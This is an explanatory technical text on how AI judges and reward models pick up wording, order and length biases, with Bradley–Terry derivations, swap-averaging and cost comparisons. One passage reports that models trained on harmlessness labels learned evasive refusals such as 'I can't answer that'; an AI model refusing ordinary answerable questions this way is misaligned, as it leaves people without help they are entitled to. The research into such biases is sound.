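A judge that chooses between two responses detects smaller differences than one that rates them separately, but those differences may be irrelevant. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open-weight judges. They recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its facts. The rewritten response became the winner in about 35% of cases when the judge chose between the two, but in 9% when it rated them separately.

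Order bias is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers combined the verdicts from both orders. Some of the new verdicts may have been reasonable, though, since tone can be part of a good answer to an open-ended question.

Ratings may also look more robust simply because they produce more ties. In a second test, judges assessed only whether responses followed the formatting instructions, and both responses followed all of them. The judges gave the two responses identical ratings 85% to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

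Ties can't explain a third result. Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed every instruction with a response that broke at least one, and made the worse response more assertive. The two larger judges then chose the better response much less often, especially when the worse one broke only one or two instructions, but their ratings stayed about as accurate. *The Comparative Trap* likewise reports that direct comparison strengthened AI judges' preference for wordy and authoritative answers.

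### When a new wording asks for a different quality

A change in wording can alter the verdict without causing framing bias, because it may also change the question. One test is whether the verdict would change for a judge who understood both versions perfectly and applied them consistently. This judge could give different answers to "Which response is less harmful?" and "Which response is more helpful?", but would never name the same response as both better and worse.

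*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained a model using AI judgments of harmlessness. In earlier work, the company had asked people to choose the more harmless response. That instruction probably led people to favor evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", because they are harmless, and models trained on those choices often gave evasive replies.

For later tests, the researchers told people to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The annotators could have answered correctly under both versions of the instructions, but the first version left out a quality the developers wanted. Averaging the two sets of verdicts would have only partly corrected that omission.

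It is harder to say whether the two instructions in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* ask about the same quality. The short one asks only which summary is better, while the detailed one defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. These definitions might clarify the meaning of "better" or change it.

With the detailed instruction, the AI judge's agreement with human preferences rose from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and from 69.4% to 70.1% on harmlessness, but fell from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness. Agreement with people is a reasonable way to choose between prompts, but the human labelers were also following particular instructions, so a high score may partly mean that the prompt resembles those instructions.

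Even a small gain in agreement may matter after training. The researchers trained one summarization policy on labels from the short prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with step-by-step reasoning. Human evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The wording may not be the cause, because only the detailed prompt was combined with step-by-step reasoning.

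The reward model trained on labels from the short prompt matched human preferences on 77.9% of new pairs, compared with 74.2% for the other reward model. A developer who used reward-model accuracy to choose a prompt would have picked the one that led to the less popular policy.

### Why wording is harder to cancel than order

Two responses have only two possible orders, and averaging the log-odds over both cancels an order bias of fixed size.

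Wordings don't form a complete set like this. Suppose that wording k adds w_k to the log-odds of the more confident response. Averaging over K wordings gives:

average log-odds = log-odds without framing bias + (w_1 + … + w_K) / K

The last term is zero only if the wordings' effects cancel. Suppose the wordings a developer might write favor the confident response by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With a random sample of 16 wordings, the standard deviation of their average falls to 0.4 / √16 = 0.1, but the average effect of 0.5 remains however many wordings the developer adds. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove it either, because the same response is the confident one in both positions.

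*Constitutional AI* used 16 principles for judging harmlessness and picked one at random for each comparison. It reported that this made the reward model's behavior notably more robust than using one principle throughout, but gave no measurements. Varying the principles should reduce the influence of any one, but it can't remove a preference that they all share. Under one principle, the judge chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. If most of the other principles also favor politeness, the labels will favor it too.

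Some framing effects are easier to cancel because the alternatives are known. For example, five score descriptions can appear in 120 orders, and a developer can sample from all of them. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over ten orders improved agreement with human scores, and that three orders gave 70% of that improvement and five gave 87%. Asking ten times in the same order gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order barely changed the bias, while adding worked examples of the highest and lowest scores reduced it by about a third.

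A developer could also ask a judge which response is better, ask it separately which is worse, and reverse the second answer before combining the two answers. This would cancel a tendency to name a particular response whichever question is asked, provided the tendency is equally strong under both wordings. It would not correct a judge that consistently mistakes confidence for quality, since that judge would call the confident response better and the other one worse.

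No list of wordings is complete, so Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable task designs on the same items and model. Two designs can show that the labels depend on the design, but estimating how much the labels could vary requires a broader set of designs.

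## When does order bias in the labels change what a reward model learns?

Order bias does the most harm when one kind of response comes first more often than another. A reward model trained on the resulting labels can learn to prefer that kind of response even if those responses are no better. When the order is random, the same bias mostly makes quality gaps look smaller than they are, and the better response still tends to get the higher score. Adding one term to the Bradley–Terry model shows why.

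### Adding order to the Bradley–Terry model

Davidson and Beaver made this addition in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe two uses for it. In a taste test, people may prefer a sample because they tried it first, and in sport, teams usually do better at home. Davidson and Beaver multiplied the strength of whichever item comes first by a constant, γ. In terms of scores, the model becomes:

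logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j + a·b

Here logit means the log-odds, a is 1 if response i comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b is the judge's order bias, which equals the logarithm of γ. A positive b favors the first response and a negative b the second. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this form to combine the verdicts of many AI judges with a small number of human verdicts. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) also lists an order or "home advantage" effect among the options of the BradleyTerry2 software package.

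If b is 1, the first of two equally good responses wins 73% of the time. Biases this large are common in AI judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimated b for 15 judges, using answers built from true and false statements. The estimates ranged from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and seven were larger than 1 in absolute value. Stronger models also had sizable biases, including Claude Opus 4.8 (1.36) and GPT-5.1 (0.95).

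The value of b depends on the task and the prompt as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5's b was only 0.05 in this test, but about −4.7 on the news summaries in *BayesJudge* (twice the β reported there).

Human annotators may be much less biased. If order explained all of Response 2's lead in HelpSteer2-Preference, b would be about −0.13, too small to distort a reward model much. Larger biases could still cancel out between annotators or tasks in that average.

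### Separating order bias from quality

A developer who wants to remove b has to estimate it first, but it can't be estimated from some datasets. Cai and colleagues prove that b can be estimated if and only if the comparisons meet two conditions. If each response is a point and each comparison is a line between two points, there must be a path between any two points and at least one loop in which the order effects don't cancel.

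Each step around a loop counts as +1 if it goes from the response that came first to the one that came second, and −1 if it goes the other way. Adding up the log-odds with these signs cancels the quality scores, because each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is then b times the total count, so dividing by the count gives b if the count isn't zero.

The shortest loop is a single pair that the judge saw in both orders. Going from X to Y and back gives a count of 2. Three responses also give a nonzero count, even if the judge saw each pair only once. For example, if X came before Y, Y before Z, and X before Z, then going from X to Y to Z and back to X gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The count is nonzero for any loop with an odd number of steps, since an odd number of +1s and −1s can't add up to zero.

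This is consistent with *BayesJudge*'s proof that one order is not enough, because *BayesJudge* gave every pair its own quality gap. Cai and colleagues instead assume that the gaps come from a single set of scores, so the X–Z gap must equal the X–Y gap plus the Y–Z gap. They also assume that a judge has the same b on every pair. When they let b vary between pairs in simulations, with a standard deviation of up to 1, the rankings got somewhat worse but stayed better than those from a version that ignored order.

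Suppose every comparison is between an old model and a new one, and the old model's response always comes first. Each loop then alternates between old and new models, so its count is zero. Raising b by 1 and lowering every old model's score by 1 wouldn't change any predicted verdict, so we can't tell from the data whether the judge favors the first position or the old models are better.

Xu and colleagues show that more data doesn't help separate this kind of bias from quality. They studied a bias towards elaborate answers, which stays attached to a response wherever it appears. In 48 sets of verdicts, a model with a different assumed bias fit exactly as well once the quality scores were adjusted to match, and this was still true with 26 times as many comparisons. Order bias is just as hard to separate from quality if the responses never swap positions.

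Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so they contain no loops between individual responses. A reward model learns patterns that hold across prompts, so the equivalent requirement is that the text of the responses can't be used to predict which one came first. Randomizing the order guarantees this, apart from chance.

### Random order shrinks the gaps

Suppose b is 1 and one response is better by 0.5. It wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% of the time when it comes second. With random order, that averages out at just under 60%, whereas an unbiased judge would choose it 62% of the time. The usual reward-model loss has no order term, so the model reads the lower win rate as a smaller gap in quality:

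| True gap | Learned gap if b = 1 | Learned gap if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.83 |

Smaller gaps shrink by a larger percentage. If b is 1, a true gap of 0.5 shrinks by 21% and a true gap of 3 shrinks by 13%. In absolute terms, the loss at that value of b never exceeds 0.43, however large the true gap is.

The better response still wins more than half the time in every row, so the ranking does not change. Cai and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite b, although no single set of scores can match all the averaged win rates exactly.

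The experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 all had a b above 1, but each judge saw every pair in both orders, so neither answer gained an overall advantage from its position. A fit that ignored order still correctly identified all five of the best answers out of 30 for all three judges. The test was easy, though, because the best five were clearly better than the rest and each of these judges ranked only one to three sets of answers.

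Even when order bias doesn't change the ranking, it increases the number of labels needed. To tell which of two responses of nearly equal quality is better, a developer would need about 1.6 times as many labels as without the bias if b is 1, and 5.7 times as many if b is 2. Recording the order and including b in the fit would reduce these multiples to about 1.3 and 2.4.

Even with random order, the reward model may also rank responses wrongly if b differs between kinds of pairs. Suppose, as an invented example, that accuracy adds 0.5 to a response's true score and politeness adds 0.4. The judge has a b of 2 on pairs that differ in accuracy and no order bias on pairs that differ in politeness. The reward model would learn a value of 0.21 for accuracy and 0.40 for politeness. It would then score a polite, inaccurate response above a blunt, accurate one, even though the judge favored the better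 response in every training pair when averaged over both orders. The two estimates of b for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that b can vary this much between tasks, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether such variation causes this kind of error.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a similar distinction about a different bias. They suggest that distressing work could shift annotators' preferences, though they have not yet measured this. If the shifts vary around an annotator's usual preference, they act like extra noise, and averaging over many labels reduces their effect. If they persist in one direction, averaging doesn't remove them, and the reward model learns them. The same is true of order bias, except that random order leaves the learned gaps too small however many labels there are. If b were 1, a reward model trained on a million labels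 would still learn a gap of 0.40 instead of 0.5.

### Order imbalance creates false gaps

Suppose two sources, A and B, write equally good responses, but A's response comes first in 90% of pairs. If b is 1, A wins 73.1% of the pairs in which it comes first and 26.9% of the others. Its overall win rate is:

0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 26.9% = 68.5%

The Bradley–Terry model converts this 68.5% win rate into a quality gap of log(0.685 / 0.315), or about 0.78. None of this gap is real, and collecting more labels in the same way would only make the developer more confident in it.

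| Share of pairs with A first | False gap if b = 1 | False gap if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

If the judge favors the second position instead, the false gap is the same size but favors B.

Imbalance can also reverse a real difference. Suppose B is better than A by 0.5 but is shown second 90% of the time. B would win only 42% of the comparisons, and the reward model would learn that B is worse by 0.32. For the reward model to score the two equally, B would have to be good enough to beat A about 70% of the time with an unbiased judge.

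The reward model's input includes the text of a response but not its source, so the model attaches the false gap to features that differ between the sources, even if only on average, such as headings, length or a recurring phrase. Suppose 80% of A's responses have headings, compared with 20% of B's, and headings make no difference to quality. When only one response in a pair has headings, that response is A's 94% of the time, so it usually came first. In the 90% example, the model would learn a false gap of about 0.68 in favor of headings. If 60% of A's responses and 40% of B's had headings, the gap would still be 0.29. The gap would apply to any later response with headings, including those from a policy trained on the reward.

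A developer who recorded the order could correct most of this, but a typical preference dataset doesn't record it. A's win rates of 73.1% when it came first and 26.9% when it came second correspond to log-odds of +1 and −1. Their average, 0, is the true quality gap, and half their difference, 1, is b. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the estimated gap would be about 0.12, compared with 0.07 if A came first in half of them.

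### How order imbalance arises

Order imbalance doesn't require an unusual experiment. It could arise in any of these ways:

- A team compares each new model with the previous one and always lists the newer model second.
- A script puts a reference answer first and the model's answer after it.
- The responses arrive sorted by model name or by an earlier score.
- A dataset lists the chosen response before the rejected one, and someone sends the pairs to an AI judge for new labels without shuffling them.

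Cai and colleagues report that the original order of responses in PandaLM, a dataset of human preferences, is one-sided. HelpSteer2-Preference may have a milder imbalance if stronger models wrote Response 2 more often.

Order bias can change what a reward model learns even when each model comes first in half of all pairs. If one model comes first on every coding question and second on every essay, for example, the reward model could learn to favor that model's style of code and mark down its style of essay. A developer needs to check the balance within each type of task, or randomize the order separately for each pair.

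Cai and colleagues tested the effect of order imbalance on real data from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. They took the verdicts of five AI judges that were especially sensitive to order and compared a balanced set with an imbalanced one that kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons. They used these verdicts and a small number of human ones to predict other human preferences. A method that ignored both order and the differences between judges did much worse on the imbalanced set, while the methods with an order term stayed stable. Adding eight artificial judges that chose the first response 90% of the time made the simpler method even worse.

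This is good evidence that order imbalance distorts Bradley–Terry scores. However, the experiment scored whole models and did not train a reward model on their text. The size of the false gap a reward model would learn depends on how easily it can distinguish text from different sources.

### Scalar reward models and pairwise judges

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so swapping two responses can't change which one scores higher. Order bias in the labels can still make those scores wrong.

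A pairwise judge can acquire an order bias even when its training labels don't favor either position. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, describes a small network that read a language model's internal states for two replies and predicted which one people preferred. The replies appeared in random order during training. Yet when the network was tested on 8,552 pairs in both orders, it chose whichever reply came first both times for 75.8% of them.

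Kirin's earlier version of the paper missed this because the preferred reply always came first in the test. The network's accuracy was 94.9% in that order, 19.2% with the replies swapped, and 64.7% when the scores from both orders were combined. The bias was strongest after the second of five passes through the training data and had vanished by the fourth. Random order may therefore have removed it eventually, but a developer who stopped training early would have had a heavily biased judge.

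A separate test suggests that scoring replies individually loses little accuracy. Kirin trained one network to score each reply on its own and another to compare the two replies, designed so that order bias was impossible. The first picked the preferred reply 64.9% of the time and the second 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both networks worked from one small model's internal states, so larger reward models might benefit more from seeing both replies.

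Some published pairwise reward models are also sensitive to order. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, reports that an earlier model, UniRM, reversed its preference on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which reversing the order of every pair raised one judge's accuracy on one test from 29.6% to 75.8%. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) calls the result of such a bias a "spurious reward signal entangled with input ordering".

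Developers can randomize the order of the responses each time they ask for a reward, as the rubric paper does. This stops the bias from systematically favoring one kind of response, but each verdict is still biased.

### Position bias within a single prompt

Scalar reward models can still have another kind of position bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the accuracy of five such models depended on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options. Each prompt contained a question and four options, labeled A to D. The reward model scored a separate response for each option, and it was correct if it gave the right answer the highest score. The researchers moved the right answer to each position in turn. An unbiased model would be equally accurate at every position.

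All five models showed some bias. Fein and colleagues reported deviations between positions of 2% to 28%, though a few in their detailed results are smaller. The largest was for an older model based on DeBERTa, whose accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions had a standard deviation of 27.7 percentage points across the four positions. The smallest was 0.8 points, for Skywork-Llama-8B on general knowledge. The DeBERTa model favored the last option, while the four newer models favored the first option over the last.

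The bias remained when the researchers removed the letters and listed the options in an ordinary sentence. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last, which a bias toward the letter "A" can't explain.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias without retraining the models. A reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, before computing the score. Their method has three steps:

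1. Average the hidden states for responses that choose the option in a given position, and do the same for responses that choose other positions.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, p, that represents the position, and scale it to length 1.
3. Remove the part of each new hidden state, h, that lies along this direction, and compute the score from what is left:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

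With four positions, they repeated this for each one, after adjusting the directions so that they didn't overlap.

It worked best on the DeBERTa model, reducing its deviation on the mathematics questions from 27.7 to 4.3 points. It helped the other models less in the multiple-choice format. The Allen Institute for AI's reward model improved on three of the four benchmarks, for example from 10.8 to 7.9 points on mathematics, and Skywork-Qwen-8B improved on two. The other two Skywork models did not improve significantly in this format, although Skywork-Llama-8B's gap in the sentence format fell from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

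The correction had little effect on the models' general ability to pick the better response. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and most of that drop came from the DeBERTa model.

This bias concerns the position of an answer inside the prompt. The reward model still reads only one response at a time, so this differs from a judge's preference for the first or second response. Fein and colleagues did not trace the bias to the order in which annotators or AI judges had seen the training responses. That order is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The three Skywork models went through the same training pipeline, but their deviations on the mathematics questions ranged from 7.6 to 17.2 points. They started from different language models, which may have had their own position biases.

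The same correction might not work on a false gap caused by order imbalance, because that gap depends on the features that distinguish the sources. Fein and colleagues reduced a bias towards length by removing a single direction, so the same method might reduce a false gap based on length. They also found that reward models favored or penalized text typical of particular language models, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in the stronger cases. They concluded that a simple linear correction could not remove this sensitivity to style, which suggests that a developer would have to fix the imbalance in the labels before training.

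## What does averaging over both orders correct?

Swap-averaging means judging each pair in both orders and averaging the two results. It removes order imbalance, because each response appears once in each position, and it makes each label less noisy. Averaging log-odds can also correct the shrunken quality gaps, but averaging probabilities can't. Neither method removes biases that don't depend on order, such as a preference for long answers.

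### Labeling a pair in both orders

The researchers behind *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used this procedure to label pairs of summaries:

1. Give the judge instructions, the original text and the two summaries, and ask it to explain which summary is better.
2. Add the explanation to the prompt and read the log-probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token.
3. Rescale these into two probabilities that add up to 1.
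4. Swap the summaries and repeat.
5. Average the two probabilities for each summary.

Suppose that when summary X comes first, the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20, with the rest going to other tokens. Rescaling these two probabilities to sum to 1 gives X 75%. After the swap, the two tokens are equally likely, so X gets 50%. Averaging over both orders gives X 62.5% and Y 37.5%.

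The researchers trained the reward model on these averages directly, without rounding them to a winner and a loser. The loss for this pair is:

−0.625 log sigmoid(s_X − s_Y) − 0.375 log sigmoid(s_Y − s_X)

It is smallest when the reward model also gives X a 62.5% chance of winning, which means scoring X above Y by 0.51.

Swap-averaging works without knowing which position the judge favors. This was useful for the three PaLM 2 judges because they favored different positions. Among cases where a judge picked the same position in both orders, the largest judge picked the first position 94% of the time, while the two smaller ones picked the second 91% and 99% of the time. Averaging also cancels a bias toward the label "1", because the label stays with the first position while the summaries move.

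### Other AI feedback pipelines

Some later pipelines used more than two judgments per pair. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes asking the judge about each pair several times, with each response appearing equally often as option A and as option B.

Longer lists are harder to balance. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* describes Nectar, a dataset of 183,000 prompts with seven responses each. GPT-4 scored the responses, and Nectar's creators developed a method to get around GPT-4's position bias. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so the dataset contains about 3.8 million comparisons. Judging every pair in both orders would take 42 judgments per prompt. Ranking all seven responses at once takes one judgment, but they can appear in 5,040 orders, which is too many to average over.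 Seven rotations of the list would be enough to put every response in every position once.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo et al., 2024) introduced online AI feedback, which has no separate reward model. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, an AI judge picks one, and the policy learns from that choice using a method such as DPO. Both responses come from the same model, so they are often close in quality, which is when their order most affects the judge's choice. This training also requires a winner and a loser, so a developer who averages the judge's probabilities over both orders has to round the result to a single choice.

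A developer can avoid order bias by having the judge rate one response at a time. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also tested this approach, using the judge's average rating on a scale from 1 to 10 as the reward. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) replaces the binary preferences used in online AI feedback with an AI reward.

### Averaging compared with randomizing

In the earlier example with a gap of 0.5 and an order bias, b, of 1, the better response, X, had an 82% chance of winning when shown first and a 38% chance when shown second. Swap-averaging labels the pair 60% for X every time. Judging the pair once in a random order gives a label of 82% half the time and 38% the other half, which also averages 60%.

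The reward model's loss is proportional to the label, so over many pairs, averaging probabilities and randomizing the order push the scores in the same direction by the same average amount. Both lead to a learned gap of 0.40 instead of 0.5, so averaging probabilities does not reduce the shrinkage that random order causes.

Averaging does remove the variation between 82% and 38%, along with any chance imbalance in order. Suppose only 20 pairs in a dataset show whether the judge favors a rare feature, such as being written as a poem. With random order, the poem comes first in at least 12 or at most 8 of those pairs about half the time. If b is 1, such a split creates a false gap of about 0.19 or more. With 10,000 pairs, the false gap is typically about 0.01.

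The two methods are no longer equivalent if the developer rounds the labels. In the example, rounding a single judgment makes X the winner when it comes first and Y the winner when X comes second, so with random order each response wins half the time. Averaging the two judgments before rounding gives 60%, which always rounds to a win for X. As with random order, the shrinkage never changes which response is preferred. Averaging before rounding is therefore much more useful for DPO and online AI feedback than for a reward model trained on soft labels. The drawback is that rounding gives a 60% preference and a 95% preference the same label.

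### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The order bias adds b to a response's log-odds in one position and subtracts b in the other. Averaging the log-odds cancels it exactly:

| What the developer averages | X first | X second | Average | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 82% | 38% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Log-odds | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.50 |

Averaging log-odds works even if b differs from pair to pair, because b cancels within each pair. In the earlier invented example, an order bias that affected only comparisons of accuracy made the reward model give more weight to politeness than to accuracy. Averaging log-odds would correct this mistake, but averaging probabilities would not.

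The averaged probabilities also generally don't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose X is better than Y by 1, Y is better than Z by 1, and b is 2. The averaged labels imply a gap of 0.45 between X and Y and another 0.45 between Y and Z, so the gap between X and Z should be 0.90. But the averaged X–Z label implies a gap of 1.05, because averaging shrinks larger gaps proportionally less. Cai and colleagues prove that this mismatch occurs for almost any three scores whenever b isn't zero.

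They add that the misfit needn't be large. When responses are close in quality, averaging multiplies every gap by about the same factor, 0.79 if b is 1 and 0.42 if b is 2. If b were the same on every pair, a developer could largely undo this by scaling up the rewards.

Averaging log-odds has a practical disadvantage, since it depends on the judge's probabilities being accurate. Suppose a judge gives X 99.9% in one order and 20% in the other. The average probability is 60%, but the average log-odds correspond to 94%, because the extreme figure outweighs the other. A verdict without a probability can't be averaged this way, because treating it as certain would make its log-odds infinite.

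Some models often give extreme probabilities. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated seven political science studies with GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When the models compared political parties, 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, compared with 18% of JEV's and 16% of Qwen3.8-27B's. OpenAI's interface doesn't provide probabilities when GPT-6 Luna reasons before answering, and Anthropic's never provides them.

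The same study shows that averaging probabilities can make them either more or less accurate. Calibration error is the typical difference between the probability a model gives its answers and how often those answers match human judgments. These are the results for pairs of survey answers that experts had also compared:

| Model | Calibration error, one order | Calibration error, both orders averaged |
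|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.145 | 0.114 |
| JEV | 0.071 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.011 | 0.049 |

We would expect this if averaging pulls probabilities towards 50%, which helps an overconfident model but makes a well-calibrated one too cautious. However, there were only 243 pairs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

A developer who has only verdicts can instead correct the shrinkage by fitting the earlier model that includes an order term, provided b is roughly the same for every pair.

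### Biases that survive the swap

If a judge always picks the first response, averaging over both orders gives 50:50 on every pair. This removes the order bias, but the label contains no information about quality.

Averaging probabilities can preserve some information that averaging verdicts loses. Suppose a judge gives the second response a 95% probability of being better when that response is X, and 70% when it is Y. The judge picks the second response both times, so X and Y each win once. But X's probabilities are 95% and 30%, which average to 62.5%, a preference for X.

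Even so, averaging didn't make the smallest PaLM 2 model a good judge. Its averaged labels matched human preferences on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest model. The smallest model picked the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs. If its averaged labels were no better than chance on those pairs, they must have been right on about 79% of the rest. The same calculation gives about 84% for the largest model, which picked the same position on 18% of pairs. Order bias could therefore account for much of the difference between the two models, although small models also judge less well for other reasons.

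Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a preference for length, because that preference favors the same response in both orders. Suppose the judge adds c to the log-odds of the longer response and b to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. If the longer response is better by g, its log-odds are g + c + b when it comes first and g + c − b when it comes second. The average is g + c, so b cancels and c remains. If the longer response is worse by 0.5 and c is 0.8, its average log-odds are 0.3, and it still wins.

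Averaging the AI judge's labels over both orders did not stop the RLAIF policy from writing longer summaries. Its summaries averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 before reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the longer summaries 71% of the time, but the researchers estimated that this would fall to 59% at equal length. The results were similar for a policy trained on human labels. Its summaries averaged 161 characters, and evaluators preferred them 73% of the time, or an estimated 61% at equal length. The AI judge may therefore have been no more biased towards length than people were, and some of the extra length may have been useful.

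Averaging over both orders cannot show whether a preference for length is a bias. *BA-DPO* (2026), which describes a method for removing annotators' biases during DPO, notes that preference data determine those biases only up to a common offset. If all annotators favor long answers, the data can show who favors them most, but the developer has to decide whether the shared preference is a bias or part of what makes an answer good.

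### Is the second judgment worth its cost?

Swap-averaging doubles the number of judgments, which roughly doubles the cost of labeling. The RLAIF paper estimated that labeling a pair in both orders cost $0.057 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label.

Prices have since fallen so far that a second judgment of short texts costs almost nothing. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's study, GPT-6 Luna cost about $0.012 per 1,000 comparisons of short survey answers at batch prices. Repeating all 28,040 comparisons in the other order would have cost about 34 cents. The second judgment costs more when responses are long or the judge writes out its reasoning.

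The alternative is to spend the same money on labeling twice as many pairs once each, in random order. Suppose a developer can afford 2,000 judgments and wants to know how often responses with headings beat responses without them. Assume that headings make no difference overall, and that the judge always gives the same verdict when it sees the same pair in the same order. The standard error of the estimated win rate would then be:

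| Flip rate | 1,000 pairs in both orders | 2,000 pairs in one random order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 30% | 1.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 80% | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

When the flip rate is below 50%, judging a new pair is more informative than judging the same pair again in the other order, because the second judgment usually repeats the first. Most published flip rates are below 50%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's was about 80% on news summaries, and swapping is better at any rate above 50%. The calculation includes the cost of judging new pairs but not of obtaining them, so it understates the case for swapping when a developer has few prompts or has to pay to generate more responses.

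Research on noisy labels in general supports the same conclusion. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (*Quantity vs Quality*, 2022) trained classifiers on images of digits with deliberately corrupted labels. As the noise increased, relabeling old examples became more valuable relative to labeling new ones.

The budget can matter too. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), weak labels cost $0.10 and high-quality ones $1. Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, and buying only high-quality ones worked best above $1,024. The comparison with judging both orders is loose, because the high-quality labels cost ten times as much as the weak ones and a second judgment from the same judge doesn't correct its other mistakes. But *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* reports that extra preference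 data brought only marginal gains in reward-model accuracy, which weakens the case for buying more pairs once a dataset is large.

Collecting more than two judgments per pair may not help. The RLAIF researchers sampled 16 explanations in each order, for 32 judgments per pair. Agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the temperature. They suggested that random sampling produced worse explanations.

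Denney and DiGiuseppe's results show that a second judgment can add little when the order bias is small. JEV compared each of 1,402 survey answers about interest rates with twenty others chosen at random, judging every pair in both orders. Its verdict flipped on 8.8% of pairs. Repeating an identical request changed the winner only 1.4% of the time, so most of the flips were due to order. Yet the Bradley–Terry scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982. Accuracy against the experts was 80.0% in the original order, 79.8% in the reverse order and 79.6% with the two averaged.

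Nearly all the flips occurred when JEV was unsure. Its verdict flipped on 37% of the pairs where it assigned its choice a probability below 50%, which was possible because it could also call a tie. It flipped on none of the 12,103 pairs where that probability was above 95%. Pairs below 70% made up about a third of the total and contained about 98% of the flips. A developer could therefore skip most of the repeat judgments by judging only the uncertain pairs in both orders, provided the judge's probabilities indicate which verdicts are likely to flip.

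The high correlation also depends on how the pairs were arranged. Each answer was compared with many others, and random pairing gave no group of answers a consistent advantage. Another of the replicated studies ordered the political parties within each of its 347,801 pairs by country and then by party name. JEV picked the first party 46.6% of the time, which could reflect either an order bias or real differences between the parties. Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that an order bias would not average out here, because it would shift the scores of parties listed early relative to those listed late.

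## What is gained and lost by discarding pairs whose verdict flips?

Consistency filtering discards every pair on which the verdict flips. This removes much of the order bias from the remaining labels, and all of it if the two judgments are independent. But most of the discarded pairs are close in quality, and the remaining labels make quality gaps look larger than they are. Whether the trained model ends up better or worse is unclear, because the most relevant experiments filtered on something other than order.

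### What developers do with a flipped pair

A developer can drop a flipped pair, call it a tie, or keep a soft label, such as a 55% chance that X is better. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the first two. To train a judge, they collected verdicts from GPT-3.5 and removed every pair whose verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped, leaving 300,000 examples. When they used the judge to compare models, they counted flips as ties. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) also counted flips as ties, but to measure GPT-4's preference for long answers rather than to build training data.

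In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) kept pairs whose verdict flipped. ChatGPT scored both responses in each order, and the response with the higher average score won. They did exclude pairs in which both answers to a mathematics or multiple-choice question were wrong, by giving them an equal label that added nothing to the reward model's loss. Averaging the two orders still left the judge's labels right on only 48% of multiple-choice pairs. This rose to 82% when the researchers also checked the responses against the correct answers.

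Recent projects vary in how they handle flips. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a model that ranks products for online shoppers, was trained on about 4,400 pairs on which judges from two model families agreed in both orders. *TUR-DPO* (2026) describes keeping ties and uncertain pairs but giving them less weight. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks the winner of a flipped pair at random.

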